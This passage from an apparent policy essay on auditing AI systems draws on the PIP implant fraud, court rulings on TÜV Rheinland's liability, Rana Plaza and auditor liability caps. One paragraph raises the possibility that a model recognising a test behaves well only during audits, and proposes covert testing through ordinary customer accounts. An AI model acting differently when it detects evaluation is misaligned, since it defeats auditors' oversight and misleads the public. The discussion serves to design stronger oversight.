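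National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any reason for suspicion. In 2020, ruling on a health insurer's claim, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Women with the same implants and certificate could therefore have different rights depending on where they sued.

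The 2017 answer makes it hard to hold a certifier responsible for a well-hidden fraud. If a certifier must investigate only when it has evidence, and can find evidence only by investigating, it can avoid the duty by not looking. EU legislators saw this problem and now require notified bodies for medical devices to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. The AI Act does not require surprise visits. The power to withdraw a certificate is no substitute for them, since TÜV Rheinland had that power throughout and did not know it had reason to use it.

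### Why one remedy does not fit every failure

An audit can fail the public even when no auditor has lied or made a mistake. Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, cite the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers. TÜV India had audited the facility against a supplier code of conduct that did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

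| What went wrong | Example | What could have revealed it | What an "auditor of auditors" could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody did an audit | Some New York employers, though outsiders cannot tell which | A compulsory list of employers and the tools they use | Very little, because it sees only audits that exist |
| The audit measured the wrong thing | Random scores in New York; Rana Plaza | Comparing the criteria with the harm that people fear | Change the criteria, if it has authority over them |
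| The verdict was wrong and nobody noticed | PIP | Surprise visits, purchase records and tests of finished products | Repeat a sample of audits |

Even with a PCAOB for AI, developers could therefore avoid audits unless a law also required them. That law would need a clear test for who must comply. Otherwise, a frontier developer could decide that the rules don't cover its most dangerous internal model, much as some New York employers may have exempted themselves. A threshold based on something the developer can't easily redescribe, such as training compute, would be harder to avoid than one based on how much its staff rely on the model's output.

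Repeating an audit doesn't help if the criteria are wrong. Under the White House Accord, two excellent teams could both confirm that a filter works "as intended" without asking whether it blocks enough dangerous questions. Someone has to check whether the criteria address the danger, and a biologist with no interest in auditing may be the best person to do it.

PIP is the most worrying example for AI, because deception was the cause. PIP's staff had to hide containers of silicone before each visit, but a model that recognises a test might behave well without anyone telling it to, and its developer could sincerely believe the result. Just as an inspector might buy an implant from a shop, an auditor could test the model through an ordinary customer's account, without warning the developer, and compare the answers with those it gave during the audit.

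### Should auditors pay for their mistakes?

The women who sued TÜV Rheinland wanted compensation, but letting injured people sue certifiers also affects how certifiers work. If an invoice check takes a day and a missed fraud could cost the certifier millions, it will probably check the invoices. Lawsuits also show judges evidence that an oversight body might never see. And liability gives the auditor's insurer a reason to ask how the auditor works before covering it.

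Courts have long worried about how far an auditor's liability should extend. In 1931, New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence, although the lender had relied on the firm's certificate of a borrower's accounts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud. An AI evaluator has even more reason to worry about open-ended liability, since millions of people may use the model it examined.

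Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, could face liability out of proportion to their fees and to their part in the harm. Auditors would then rationally refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need independent scrutiny. A developer might also sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt its share price. Developers may be more likely to sue than victims, because they have better lawyers and know exactly who wrote the report. If so, liability could even make auditors more lenient.

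Suppose an evaluator charges $400,000 to test a model, and missing a serious fault would cause $100 million of harm. The evaluator has a 2% chance of missing such a fault and losing a lawsuit over it. An extra week of tests would cost $50,000 and reduce that chance to 1%.

With full liability, the extra week saves the evaluator an expected $1 million in damages, so it is worth doing. But the remaining 1% chance also costs an expected $1 million, two and a half times the fee, and the evaluator will probably turn the job down. With no liability, it will take the job but has no financial reason to do the extra tests, apart from its reputation. If the law capped damages at $6 million, the extra week would save $60,000 for a cost of $50,000, and the evaluator could add the remaining $60,000 of expected liability to its fee. Such caps exist in accounting, where German law, for example, limits what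 the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million per audit.

Any cap on an auditor's liability leaves some victims without full compensation from the auditor, which is acceptable only if they can still claim against the model's developer. Nobody yet knows the true probabilities for AI audits, so legislators would have to guess at the right cap.

Full liability is a risk even for careful AI evaluators, because professionals in the field often don't agree on what reasonable care is. A careful evaluator can't be sure a jury will find that it took reasonable care, and legal costs could bankrupt it even if it wins. Defenders of full liability can reply that careful auditors have nothing to fear, because negligence law punishes only those who fail to take reasonable care. This is a good answer only where professionals agree on what such care is.

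Auditors who cannot refuse a job can protect themselves through wording. They can narrow the scope, state that only the client may rely on the report, or conclude only that no problems came to their attention. Each can honestly describe limited work, but together they can make the report useless to anyone outside the company. According to Faveri and Auld, the narrow scope of the code at Rana Plaza kept questions of legal liability from arising.

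Brundage and colleagues favour a limited safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They want legislators to draft it carefully so that victims can still hold the developer or the auditor liable. The best-practice condition would give auditors a reason to meet a standard rather than write less. But if the profession alone sets that standard, an auditor could win protection by following a weak one.

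A reasonable compromise would be full liability for auditors who knowingly mislead, capped liability for carelessness, and compulsory insurance so that even a small non-profit could pay up to the cap. This would work best for failures that harm identifiable people fairly soon, such as biased hiring software or a faulty medical device. If a model helped someone release a deadly pathogen, the damage would exceed what any evaluator or its insurer could pay, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. Assurance that a model won't give such help therefore has to depend mainly on inspections before the model is released.
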